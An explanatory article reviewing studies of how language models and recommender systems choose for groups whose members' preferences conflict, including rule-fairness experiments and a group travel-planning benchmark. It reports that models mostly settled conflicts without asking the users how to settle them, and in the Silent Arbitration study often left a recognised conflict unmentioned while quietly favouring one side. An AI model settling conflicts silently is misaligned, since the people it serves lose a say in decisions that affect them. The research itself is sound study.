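When authority over the rule was unspecified, GPT named a single option on 93.3% of the conflict profiles, Claude on 97.9% and Qwen on 96.1%. The models therefore usually settled the disagreement between the two people without first asking how they wanted to settle it. GPT most often did not name a single option, on about 80 of 1,200 profiles. About 70 of those had computer-generated ratings, and GPT almost always named one option when the profiles used film ratings.

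In the retained condition, Claude and Qwen never committed to an option on a conflict profile, and GPT did so once in 1,200. In the delegated condition, all three always committed.

The models also did more under the retained condition than decline to answer. In at least 99.9% of the answers, they set out which option each approach would give and asked which approach the user wanted. Du calls this *structured deferral*. On a profile where C has the highest sum and D has the highest minimum, the user learns that the choice is between C and D and what each one costs, and doesn't have to work through ten numbers. (Whether assistants ought to do this by default is a separate matter.)

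The prompt, though, had told the models to consult the user if reasonable approaches diverged, and they did. This is good evidence that users can get structured deferral by asking for it, but hardly anyone would think to type that instruction. The unspecified condition is a better guide to ordinary chats, and in that condition the models mostly answered without asking.

The two control groups show when the models treated a question as necessary. The table gives the percentage of profiles on which each model committed to an option in the retained condition.

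| | Rules conflict | Same favorite | Different favorites, rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.08% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 98.5% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0% | 82.8% | 20.3% |

When both people had the same favorite, GPT and Claude almost always recommended it. Qwen did not recommend it for about one profile in six, although there was nothing to trade off.

The last column is less straightforward because other rules, such as most pleasure, can still choose a different option when the additive rule and least misery agree. GPT nearly always asked in such cases, so it seems to have interpreted the instruction strictly. Claude answered about two-thirds of the time, in effect treating one option as good enough for any approach worth considering. Claude's interpretation would suit an assistant choosing a restaurant, while GPT's might suit one choosing a house. The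 prompt didn't indicate which was wanted.

A model can detect a conflict without mentioning it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small to mid-sized models two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeker and risk-avoider, with equal authority and no rule for resolving the clash. When asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied together, the models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time. When given a task to do, they stated that the roles were incompatible in only 22% of their answers, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%.

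Nearly half of the answers (45%) took one side. Of the answers that looked like a compromise, 35% still leaned towards one role. Between buyer and seller, 62% of the apparent compromises leaned towards the buyer. The roles were instructions to a single model, not real people, and another language model scored the answers, so these percentages can't be applied to a couple choosing a washing machine. But the same gap between recognizing a conflict and mentioning it appears between Du's retained and unspecified conditions. The findings on compromises also suggest that a group should check who gets what under a "balanced" plan, since it may still favour one person.

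### Which side the models took

Du counted how often models chose the additive winner on the conflict profiles. The table gives this as a share of the answers that named an option. Nearly all the other answers in that group named the least-misery winner.

| | Computer-generated, unspecified | Computer-generated, delegated | Film ratings, unspecified | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
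| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

The outcome for two people with a conflict profile would therefore depend on which assistant they used. With computer-generated ratings and no instruction about which rule to use, GPT nearly always maximized the total, while Claude protected the less satisfied person more than half the time. In the earlier example, where C had the highest sum and D the highest minimum, GPT and Qwen gave the combined score as their reason for choosing C in the delegated condition, and Claude gave the higher minimum as its reason for choosing D.

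The models' ability to calculate doesn't explain the differences. When prompts named a rule, the models gave 1,500 answers on 250 of these same computer-generated conflict profiles, and all were correct. A model that picks D when no rule is named can still find C when asked for the highest sum.

The largest difference between the two sets of ratings is GPT's drop from 95.5% to 55.6%, which the experiment doesn't explain. People's film ratings may bunch around three or four stars, so that the additive winner often leads by only half a star, which is a poor reason to leave somebody with a film they dislike. Or the star scale itself may have prompted GPT to read the numbers differently. Whatever the cause, the 95.5% would have been a bad forecast of how GPT treats ratings from people.

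To compare the unspecified and delegated conditions fairly, Du used only profiles on which a model chose one of the two rules' winners in both. With computer-generated ratings, delegation moved GPT away from the additive rule by 13.8 percentage points, while Claude moved towards it by 8.5 and Qwen by 22.3. With film ratings, Claude moved towards it by 13.1 points and Qwen by 24.9. GPT's change there was 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 7.6, so GPT may not have changed.

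The net change is small, but the width of the interval implies that GPT switched between the two winners on roughly 230 of the 590 film profiles, with nearly as many switches in one direction as in the other. Averaged over hundreds of pairs of people, GPT behaved much the same under both prompts, though it often chose different films for the same pair under the two prompts.

The delegated prompt handed over authority and also asked for an explanation, so Du acknowledges that comparing it with the unspecified prompt can't isolate the effect of handing over authority. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that asking a model to explain its decision may also influence that decision. Claude and Qwen may have moved towards the additive rule because "I added up your scores" is easy to write in one line, although "I avoided leaving anyone unhappy" is hardly more difficult. Adding a request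 for an explanation to the unspecified prompt would show how much of the shift the request accounts for.

### Does a mixed record mean a changeable model?

Claude's 43.9% could come from switching at random between two rules, but it could also come from one fixed rule that agrees sometimes with addition and sometimes with least misery. Multiplying the two ratings is one such rule. In the profile worked through earlier, C has ratings of 1 and 9 and D has 4 and 4, so the products are 9 and 16 and D wins, as it does under least misery. If the first person rated C at 3 instead, its product would be 27 and C would win, as it would under addition. Du describes the choices as consistent with a rule's winner, without inferring that the model followed the rule.

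Repeating the question gives some idea of how much of a model's choice is chance. Du gave each model 250 conflict profiles twice in identical words, with authority unspecified. The outcome changed on 8.0% of the profiles for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. If Qwen had chosen at random on every profile, with a 59% chance of picking the additive winner, its two answers would have differed almost half the time. The same is true for Claude, with a 44% chance. Both models changed their answers far less often than that, so their choices depended mostly on the ratings.

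GPT's rare departures from addition, by contrast, may have been nearly random slips. If it picks the additive winner 95.5% of the time, two independent tries should differ on about 9% of the profiles, close to the 8.0% that Du observed. Both comparisons assume that the shares from the main experiment also hold for these 250 profiles, and with so few departures the GPT figure is weak evidence.

Du then presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurant and as a choice of travel option, and counted how often the outcome differed from that of the abstract version.

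| | Identical repeat | Restaurant wording | Travel wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

Without the identical repeat as a baseline, all of these changes would look like effects of wording. For Claude, the restaurant wording made no more difference than asking again. For GPT, both wordings nearly doubled the rate of change, or 17 to 18 more profiles out of 250, and Qwen moved in the same direction. Restaurants and journeys may suggest different ideas of fairness, even when the numbers are the same.

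The way a prompt presents a conflict also mattered in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. They described the same two roles in three ways, including as one combined persona and as two personas side by side. Switching between these descriptions changed the mix of dominance, compromise and separate answers almost nine times as much as rewording a single description did. Two personas side by side led to more answers that treated each role separately, and blending their traits led to more one-sided answers. An assistant may handle "we like quiet places and lively places" differently from a separate message from each friend.

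The shares are tendencies that held for certain prompts, ratings and model versions in mid-2026, so it would be wrong to call GPT an additive model or Claude a least-misery model. On the computer-generated profiles, a person with unusual or strong dislikes would have done better with Claude than with GPT, and the difference was far too large to be noise, but nobody could rely on either model to protect that person on a given evening.

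Du doesn't compare the models with people, so we can't tell whether any of them chose as the two users would have. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), an older study of a related task, had models divide goods among several people and found that every model's pattern of choices differed significantly from that of human participants. GPT-4o came closest in most cases, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were rather inconsistent. Models and people differed most on equitability, the idea that everyone should value their own share equally. Both preferred to discard an item of little value to anyone rather than give it to one person and make another envious. All of these models are now old, and dividing items fairly is easier than choosing one restaurant fairly, because each person ends up with something.

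Tests with two people can't show whether a model sides with the majority, which could matter a great deal in larger groups. Among four friends, three might mildly prefer a restaurant that the fourth can't stand, and a model might side with the three. Waterschoot and colleagues tested groups of four, but they used random ratings and a method that can hardly tell the rules apart.

Both experiments also relied on numerical ratings and ended after one answer, so nobody could object to the model's choice. Group chats seldom end with the first suggestion. A friend who gets a bad deal can object, and the model may then give way to her, or to whoever objects most.

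## Is there a best rule, and can a model pick it for each group?

One way to compare aggregation rules is to ask people to judge the results. Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023) did this in two studies in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*. People recruited online read about an invented group of friends and saw the friends' ratings of some restaurants, along with one recommendation for the group. They then marked, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that the recommendation was fair to all the members, that the members would agree on it, and that the members would be satisfied with it.

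The first study had 399 participants and used a very small problem, in which four friends chose among three restaurants that they had rated from 1 to 5. Each participant saw the choice given by one of five rules. The rules were the additive rule, least misery, most pleasure, approval voting (with a threshold of 3) and *majority voting* (MAJ), which scores each option by its most common rating.

| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Sum | Lowest | Chosen by |
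|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 | Least misery |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 | Additive, approval voting, majority |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | Most pleasure |

Participants rated most pleasure below every other rule on all three statements, which is unsurprising because it sends four friends to a restaurant that three of them rated 1. The choice between A and B is closer, and it makes this a conflict profile. Participants thought least misery was fairer than approval voting and majority voting, but they did not expect the friends to be significantly happier with its choice or significantly more likely to agree on it. The additive rule was not rated significantly less fair than least misery, although it chose the same restaurant as approval voting and majority voting. The study therefore compared three restaurants rather than five rules, and it shows at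 most that participants saw A as somewhat fairer than B.

Even that result depends on how researchers question participants. Barile and colleagues reused the ratings from a 2019 study by Tran and colleagues, in which least misery had done worse than the additive rule, approval voting and majority voting. Each participant in the 2019 study went through six rules in turn and judged the accompanying explanations, while each participant in the newer work judged a single recommendation. Some of the newer participants also read one or two sentences about the rule behind the recommendation, which made no measurable difference to their scores in either of the 2023 studies.

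### Four kinds of group

The second study, with 288 participants, used five friends and ten restaurants and varied how the friends' tastes differed. The *uniform* group had five friends with similar tastes, while the *divergent* group had no two friends with similar tastes. The *minority* group had four friends with similar tastes and one dissenter. The *coalitional* group had two camps of two and three friends.

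Barile and colleagues defined similarity by the distance between two people's lists of ratings. If $u$ and $v$ are the two lists, then

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\lVert u - v \rVert}{D_{\max}}$$

where $\lVert u - v \rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance and $D_{\max}$ is the distance between two people who disagree as much as the scale allows on every restaurant. Two friends counted as similar at 0.539 or above and as dissimilar at 0.408 or below. On a scale from 1 to 5, these cut-offs work out to a typical gap (the root mean square) of at most 1.84 stars for similar friends and at least 2.37 for dissimilar ones. "Uniform" is therefore a generous label. One member of the uniform group rated a restaurant 4 that two others rated 1.

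With turn-taking added, there were six rules. Each participant judged all four groups under one of them, so 48 people judged each rule. Participants read that the friends ate out every month, did not want to go back to a recent restaurant, and had already been to the rule's first three choices. The recommendation was the rule's fourth choice. The three earlier visits gave the turn-taking rule a history of turns to use.

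The marks were higher for the uniform group and the two camps than for the divergent group and the group with one dissenter. The best-liked rule also changed from group to group:

- For the uniform group, turn-taking and most pleasure did best.
- For the two camps, turn-taking and majority voting did best.
- For the divergent group, the additive rule did best.
- For the group with one dissenter, most pleasure did much worse than the rest. The additive rule was slightly ahead of the others, but not significantly.

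Barile and colleagues concluded that a group recommender should choose its rule based on how the group is divided. They advise against the most pleasure rule when there is one dissenter, and suggest the additive rule when the type of group is unclear.

They also cite Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, as a reason not to expect one rule to be best everywhere. The theorem applies only to methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It proves that no such method can meet a short list of modest conditions at once, one of which is that no single person always gets their way. The additive rule also uses the size of the ratings, so the theorem doesn't rule it out if people's ratings are comparable. The case against a single best rule therefore has to come from the judgments themselves.

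### The fourth restaurant

Those judgments look different given which restaurants the participants were judging. Barile and colleagues report the ratings for all four groups and each rule's ranking, so readers can add up the stars that the five friends gave to each rule's fourth choice, out of a maximum of 25.

| Group | Additive | Approval voting | Majority | Least misery | Most pleasure | Turn-taking |
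|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 23 | 23 |
| Two camps | 16 | 15 | 21 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| One dissenter | 18 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| Divergent | 16 | 17 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

In the uniform group, two restaurants had 23 stars each. Under the additive rule, the friends had already been to both, so the participants judged a fourth dinner at a restaurant with fewer stars. Under turn-taking and most pleasure, one of the two was left for the fourth dinner. The friends went to the same four restaurants under the additive rule and turn-taking, only in a different order, so a participant judging all four dinners together would have had little reason to prefer either rule.

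Something similar happened with the two camps. Everybody rated one restaurant 4 or 5, and by the fourth dinner only majority voting and turn-taking had not yet used it. Over the four dinners, the additive rule gave the friends 78 stars in total, compared with 72 for turn-taking and 70 for majority voting. Turn-taking spread its stars more evenly (13 to 16 per friend, against 12 to 18), so there is a case for it, but the ratings for the fourth dinner don't support that case.

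Ties also affected the results. In the group with one dissenter, eight of the ten restaurants had a 5 from somebody, so most pleasure scored them equally and the ranking listed them in numerical order. The fourth happened to be one that the dissenter rated 5 and everybody else rated 1. If that restaurant had been last in the table, the fourth would have been the one with the most stars. Most pleasure is still partly to blame, because a rule that scores those two restaurants equally is risky for such a group. In the divergent group, every restaurant had a 1 from at least one friend, so least misery scored them all equally, and participants judged whichever was fourth on the list.

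The divergent group is the most informative about what people value, because the six fourth choices had nearly equal totals. Participants preferred the additive rule's restaurant, rated 3, 3, 1, 5 and 4, to others with slightly higher totals, such as one rated 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. Only one friend rated the preferred restaurant below 3, while two friends rated each of the other fourth choices below 3. People may have been counting the friends who would be unhappy, which none of the six rules does, but one table is weak evidence for that.

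The best-liked rule depended on the group. But each kind of group had only one table of ratings, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from having two camps and how much came from these ten restaurants.

### Training a small model to judge

A system could handle this variation by choosing a rule for each group. According to Barile and colleagues, some earlier systems chose by how close the members were. Drawing on anecdotal observations of a few groups, they used most pleasure for close groups, the average for intermediate ones and least misery for groups with weak ties. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict how people would judge each rule's result, and used the predictions to choose the rule.

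The training data came from the 2023 study with five friends, in which 288 people each judged four groups, for a total of 1,152 judgments. The researchers set aside 262 for testing, which left only 890 for training. To get more out of these, they gave each one to DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, along with the group's ratings and the recommendation, and asked it to justify the participant's score in two or three sentences. DeepSeek had to refer to individual members, for example by noting that one of them disliked the restaurant. Repeating this produced 5,318 examples, about six per judgment.

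The sentences are plausible reasons for scores that DeepSeek already had. Nobody recorded the participants' own reasons, but the researchers plan to collect real ones.

They then *fine-tuned* two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, by training them further on examples of one task. Given a group's ratings and a recommendation, each model writes a short justification and a score from −3 to 3 for fairness, satisfaction and consensus.

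To check the scores, Waterschoot and colleagues had the models judge recommendations for 1,180 new invented groups and compared the spread of the scores with the spread of the human ones. They used the *Wasserstein distance*, which for a scale like this is

$$W = \sum_{k=-3}^{2} \lvert F(k) - G(k) \rvert$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of human scores at or below $k$ and $G(k)$ is the same share for the model. It equals the average number of points by which one would have to move the model's scores to give them the same distribution as the human ones.

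Without fine-tuning, Llama rated almost everything as fair. Its fairness scores averaged 1.82 and hardly varied, while people's averaged 0.55 and varied widely. The distance between the two was 1.57. The fine-tuned OLMo came closest to people on all three statements, with distances of 0.70 for fairness, 0.68 for satisfaction and 0.82 for consensus. Fine-tuning helped Llama more on fairness, reducing its distance to 0.96, but plain OLMo was already closer at 0.88. The researchers report that in further experiments, plain models of up to 235 billion parameters also stayed further from the human scores than fine-tuned ones. An ordinary assistant's assurance that a plan is fair to everyone may therefore be unreliable.

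However, this check measures only whether the model gives high and low scores in the same proportions as people, not whether it gives them to the same recommendations. A program that ignored the ratings and drew scores at random from the human distribution would have a distance close to zero but would be useless for choosing a rule. The 262 judgments set aside don't solve this problem, because they came from the same pool of 24 recommendations as the training judgments. That pool combines six rules with four tables, so OLMo learned about groups from only four sets of five invented friends.

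### From six proposals to one restaurant

The finished recommender handles a group in five steps:

1. Ordinary code ranks the restaurants under each of the six rules.
2. The code takes the fourth restaurant from each ranking, because the training scenarios also assumed three earlier visits.
3. The fine-tuned OLMo scores each of the six proposals five times on fairness, satisfaction and consensus, as if five people had answered the survey.
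4. The code averages the fifteen scores for each proposal.
5. The group gets the proposal with the highest average.

This takes thirty runs of the model for each group, which can last several minutes on some hardware.

Five runs may be too few. OLMo's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 on each statement. If all of that came from variation between runs on the same proposal, an average of five runs would have a standard error of about 0.7, larger than the difference between the best and worst rules in the human test described below. Some of the spread must come from differences between proposals, so the true error is smaller, but how much smaller can't be worked out from the published figures. Waterschoot and colleagues leave the best number of runs to future work.

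### The test with people

Waterschoot and colleagues preregistered the test, publishing their plan before they collected data. They recruited 284 participants and generated 16 new groups of friends, four of each kind. Each participant judged four groups, one of each kind, and saw recommendations from only one source, either one of the six rules or the rule that the model had picked. Each of these seven conditions had about 40 people and 160 judgments. These are the average scores, on the scale from −3 to 3.

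| | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's pick | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Additive | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority voting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

According to the paper's abstract, the model's pick scored highest on satisfaction and consensus. In the results, however, it scored highest on fairness and consensus, and turn-taking scored slightly higher on satisfaction.

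The model's lead in fairness is the largest in the table, but it has the weakest statistical support. The researchers tested whether the seven conditions differed on each of three statements, so they required a p-value below 0.017. Only consensus met that threshold, with a p-value of 0.012, compared with 0.032 for satisfaction and 0.068 for fairness. In follow-up comparisons across all the groups, the model's pick significantly beat two of the weakest rules, majority voting on fairness and the most-pleasure rule on consensus. The researchers report no significant win over turn-taking or least misery.

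The lead over turn-taking was 0.21 for fairness and 0.07 for consensus, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7. Even if all the judgments were independent, the 0.21 difference would be only about one standard error. It may well be real, but the test was too small to tell. Detecting a real difference of that size four times out of five would take roughly 1,000 judgments per condition, six times as many as the test had.

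### Which rules the model picked

As in 2023, the scores depended strongly on the combination of rule and kind of group (p below 0.001 for all three statements). The 2026 study had four tables of ratings for each kind, so the earlier pattern was not just an accident of the four tables used in 2023, though some of its details may have been. Majority voting was among the better rules in 2023, when participants judged it fairer than approval voting, but in 2026 it was near the bottom on everything.

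The rule the model picked did best when the friends were split. When they were split into two camps, participants thought it was fairer and more likely to win agreement than the additive rule and approval voting. For groups with one dissenter, they expected more satisfaction from it than from majority voting or the most-pleasure rule. These are the rules the model picked for the 16 groups.

| Kind of group | Rules picked |
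|---|---|
| Uniform | Most pleasure (2), least misery (1), additive (1) |
| Divergent | Additive (2), approval voting (1), turn-taking (1) |
| One dissenter | Additive (2), turn-taking (2) |
| Two camps | Additive (1), turn-taking (1), least misery (1), majority voting (1) |

For the six groups where the model picked the additive rule, participants in the two conditions judged the same restaurant after the same three visits, so any difference in their scores is due to chance. The model could do better than the additive rule only in the other ten groups.

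The model picked a different rule for each of the four groups with two camps, so knowing the kind of group evidently wasn't enough to settle its choice. That would favour letting the model choose over using a fixed list like the one Barile and colleagues suggest, which has one or two rules for each kind of group. But noisy scores would also make the rule vary. Running the same groups through the system again would help to tell these explanations apart, since a stable preference would give the same rule on most runs. In a further 40 invented groups, which no people judged, the model picked most pleasure only for uniform groups (three out of ten) and used all six rules at least once for groups with two camps.

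The most-pleasure rule is safe enough for friends with similar tastes, because a place that one of them loves will usually suit the rest. The model reserved the rule for such groups, which is the best sign that it had learned something sensible. But we would expect the same from a model that had simply learned the 2023 results, in which the rule did well for the uniform group partly because of how the restaurants were numbered.

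### Strangers as judges

All the human scores, in training and in testing, came from people who were not in the group. A participant who reads that Hilary rated a restaurant 1 while two of her friends rated it 5 and a third rated it 4 may reasonably call it a fair choice, but Hilary has to eat there. Barile and colleagues expect that members might judge differently from outsiders, especially when the recommendation isn't the best one for them. They also point out that a restaurant is a smaller commitment than a trip, and that labels like "Rest6" made the decision less realistic, since participants couldn't judge the food or the neighbourhood.

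Ratings collected from each person separately also leave out what happens when people decide together. *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* (2025) gives the example of a couple buying furniture, who may choose something quite different from what either would have bought alone. On that view, a system that predicted every member's rating perfectly could still miss what the group would have chosen. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) argues that a list of recommendations is only one part of helping a group decide, and that satisfaction can't be measured directly in experiments without people. One remedy it considers promising is to have language models play the members of a group, each with their own preferences and way of negotiating. That would be cheap, but the judgments would come from simulated people instead of strangers.

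Studies with real groups are feasible. *GREAT* (2026), a tool for studying live groups as they use a recommender, was tried with 72 people in 18 groups. The 284 participants that Waterschoot and colleagues recruited could have formed 56 groups of five. Members could have rated real restaurants, received one recommendation and each scored it for themselves. The researchers could then have compared the lowest score in each group with the average, because an average across strangers hides the least satisfied member, whom the least misery rule is meant to protect.

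### A seventh rule

The rule-picking system takes a preference profile and returns one choice for the group, so it is itself an aggregation rule. It picks whichever of six proposals a model predicts outsiders will approve of most. That doesn't make it a bad rule, but someone still had to choose it, and Waterschoot and colleagues did so when they gave fairness, satisfaction and consensus equal weight. They note that one could tune the system to a single criterion instead. The model's three scores usually rise and fall together (correlations between 0.64 and 0.78), so the weights would often make no difference, but in a close case they could change which restaurant the system picks.

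The researchers used only six well-known rules to make the system transparent, which partly works. The system can tell a group that it used least misery, and anyone can check the result against the ratings. But nobody can check its choice of least misery over the additive rule in the same way, because that choice depends on fifteen scores per proposal from a fine-tuned model. If a friend who lost out asked why the system used least misery, the explanation would be that a model had predicted strangers would like the result better.

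The friends don't take part in that decision, although they may disagree about which rule suits them. The software could leave the decision to them by showing only the six proposals and the predicted scores.

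## How well do assistants learn a group's wishes and plan a trip around them?

The experiments described so far gave the models a complete table of ratings, which friends planning a trip don't have. Each friend mentions two or three wishes and may not think of the rest until somebody proposes something she dislikes, such as a 6 a.m. start. An assistant can combine only the wishes it has learned, so it needs to get people to state what they want, a process called *elicitation*, before it chooses between the additive rule and least misery. Giving each traveller a separate agent that votes for her wouldn't remove this work, because that agent would have to question her too.

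In *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well assistants both learn a group's wishes and plan a trip around them. The researchers, from Renmin University of China and Alibaba's map business AMAP, created 650 travel-planning tasks. In each one, an assistant questions a simulated group in a chat, looks up trains, hotels and sights, and submits a single itinerary.

### The travellers and their wishes

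Every task is a trip within China for two to six people, lasting two to seven days and covering one to three cities. The groups include couples, dormitory roommates and three-generation families. The sights, restaurants and fares are real, but the travellers are invented. Gemini 3 Flash wrote their wishes from anonymised profiles of real users and lists of local attractions. On average, each traveller has 23 wishes and each task contains about 97.

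Each wish has one of four strengths, which determine how a plan earns or loses points.

| Strength | If the plan includes the thing | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Must | +2 | 0 |
| Prefer | +1 | 0 |
| Avoid | −1 | 0 |
| Reject | −2 | 0 |

Every traveller also has a limit on spending, on sights per day and on active hours per day. Exceeding a limit costs two points.

Under this scoring, a plan can make up for missing a "must". If it leaves out the one museum that a traveller insisted on, it fails to gain two points but loses none, and two dishes she mildly likes would make up the difference. A plan that costs more than she is willing to pay loses two points, however large the excess, and gets them back by including a single must-see attraction. The friend with 400 euros for four days away would probably object to that trade.

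The software keeps three tables for each traveller. The first holds her true wishes, which the agent can't see. The second holds the agent's estimate of those wishes. The third is a copy of the first, changed to reflect any compromise she has accepted.

A language model plays each traveller. She opens with a message revealing one to three wishes, then stays silent unless the agent addresses her, someone proposes something she strongly opposes, or she wants to look up a fact. Her instructions forbid her to volunteer other wishes, so the agent has to ask. The whole group sees the conversation, and a simulated traveller will readily tell five companions her spending limit, which some real travellers would find hard.

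When wishes conflict, the agent can ask one person to give way. Some travellers are instructed to agree, up to twice each, while the others politely refuse to give up a strong wish. The agent can also split the party for a few hours, with a penalty of one point for each subgroup beyond the first. Everyone still shares the same hotels and travels between cities together.

Suppose that one friend must see a temple that another refuses to visit, and nothing else is at stake.

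| What the agent does | Friend who wants the temple | Friend who refuses it | Cost of splitting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both without asking | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips the temple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Splits the party | +2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Persuades the second friend to come | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Persuasion gets the highest total because once the second friend agrees, her refusal is removed from the scoring table. She still spends the afternoon at a temple she didn't want to see, but the score doesn't count this as a loss. Real people who say "fine, let's go" sometimes still mind a lot.

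### Four measures, two of them rules

The first measure, preference completeness, is the share of the travellers' wishes, after compromises, that the agent's record contains:

$$\text{PC} = 100\cdot\frac{\sum_i \text{collected}_i}{\sum_i \text{possible}_i}$$

Wrong entries don't lower this score, so an agent could raise it by guessing.

For the next two measures, let $u_i$ be the points that traveller $i$ gets from the plan, $n$ the size of the group, and $c$ the total cost of splitting the party. Group utility and group fairness are

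$$\text{GU} = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n - c}{n}, \qquad \text{GF} = 100 \times \frac{\text{lowest } u_i}{\text{highest } u_i}$$

The last measure, plan validity, is the percentage of plans that pass all nine automatic checks, on matters such as opening hours, overlapping activities and having a hotel for every night.

Group utility is the additive rule with a penalty for splitting the group. Group fairness is similar to least misery, but it compares the lowest score with the highest instead of using the lowest alone. Here are three possible plans for three travellers who stay together.

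| Plan | Points for each traveller | Utility | Lowest | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 14, 12, 4 | 10 | 4 | 29 |
| Y | 9, 9, 8 | 8.7 | 8 | 89 |
| Z | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Plan X scores highest under the additive rule and plan Y under least misery. Plan Z scores highest on fairness, although all three travellers would be better off with Y, so fairness alone is not a sound basis for choosing a plan. Cheng and colleagues report utility and fairness side by side and don't declare either X or Y the better plan.

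However, the agent's instructions are to maximise the sum of everyone's points, which favours X by 30 to 26. An agent that follows them correctly would choose X and score 29 out of 100 for fairness. A low fairness score in this test is therefore poor evidence of what a model does when nobody names a rule. Du tested that more directly with "unspecified" prompts.

The fairness formula also goes wrong when plans break more wishes than they fulfil. If two travellers get 10 and −2 points, fairness is −20, which at least looks bad. If they get −1 and −4, the formula gives 400, four times the score of a perfectly even plan, and if the higher of the two gets 0, it gives no answer. The paper describes no special treatment for these cases. They are probably rare, because average utility was between 5.7 and 10.5 points for every model, but a few such values could distort an average over 650 tasks. (The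 code is public, so this would be easy to check.)

Even when all the scores are positive, the ratio depends on how much each person asked for. If one traveller's wishes are worth at most 20 points and another's at most 5, a plan that gives both of them everything has a fairness of 25. The second traveller looks neglected because she asked for less. This is the comparability problem again, caused here by differences in the length of people's wish lists rather than in how they rate things.

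### What the agents achieved

Cheng and colleagues ran each of nine models three times on all 650 tasks. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| | Wishes recovered | Utility | Fairness | Valid plans | Rounds of chat | Compromises per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 10.5 | 54 | 8% | 7.3 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 9.7 | 52 | 7% | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 8.6 | 45 | 12% | 4.3 | 0.38 |
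| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 7.2 | 48 | 1% | 8.9 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18% | 6.2 | 49 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.31 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered about twice as many of the travellers' wishes as any other model, and each of the others recovered less than a third. GPT-5.1 reached 31% after almost nine rounds of chat, a modest gain over Qwen3-30B, which hardly chatted at all and still recovered 18%, partly from the opening messages. The models usually stopped well short of the limits of 15 rounds for easy tasks, 20 for medium ones and 25 for hard ones, so a lack of rounds doesn't explain the low recovery. The instructions had also warned them that travellers would reveal nothing further unless asked, and that the chat would end as soon as the agent submitted a plan.

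Some of the missing wishes may be ones that a traveller stated but the agent recorded incorrectly. The measure matches entries field by field, and the fields separate strong wishes from weak ones, so an agent that records "I'd rather not" as a refusal should get no credit for that wish.

Learning more wishes improved the plans less than one would expect. DeepSeek learned twice as much about its travellers as Qwen3.6-Max did, but its plans were worth only 0.8 points more per person, less than the value of one mild preference. One likely reason is that Gemini wrote the wishes under instructions to favour top-ranked attractions, so an agent that sends everyone to the famous sights will fulfil many wishes it did not learn. This approach may work for real tourists too, but it works worst for those with unusual tastes, whom an assistant most needs to question.

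Fairness fell from about 75 for pairs to about 35 for groups of six. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that coordination gets disproportionately harder as groups grow. Part of the fall comes from the formula, though, because the gap between the lowest and highest of six numbers is usually wider than the gap between two. If every traveller's points varied at random around the same average, with just enough spread to give pairs a fairness of 75, a rough calculation puts groups of six at about 50 with equally good coordination. The remaining 15 points could reflect worse coordination, but they could also reflect differences between the groups, since couples shared many of their tastes by design and dormitory roommates shared fewer.

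### Clashes that nobody discussed

The agents rarely negotiated. Averaged over four of the models, 67% of tasks ended without an accepted compromise, although at least one traveller liked something that another disliked in 77% of the tasks, and the average task had 7.5 such clashes. The researchers designed the tasks to contain conflict, so the figures for clashes don't show how often real groups disagree.

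Cheng and colleagues suggest two causes. An agent that knows a third of the wishes can't notice most of the clashes, and the agents often planned around clashes they could see. The instructions may be a third cause. They present compromise as an option when the scoring rules make a trade-off hard to judge, and otherwise encourage the agent to decide for itself and submit the plan. An agent that adds up points will find few trade-offs hard to judge. Better instructions might not be enough, though, because the models that mostly answered Du's conflict profiles without asking had no such encouragement.

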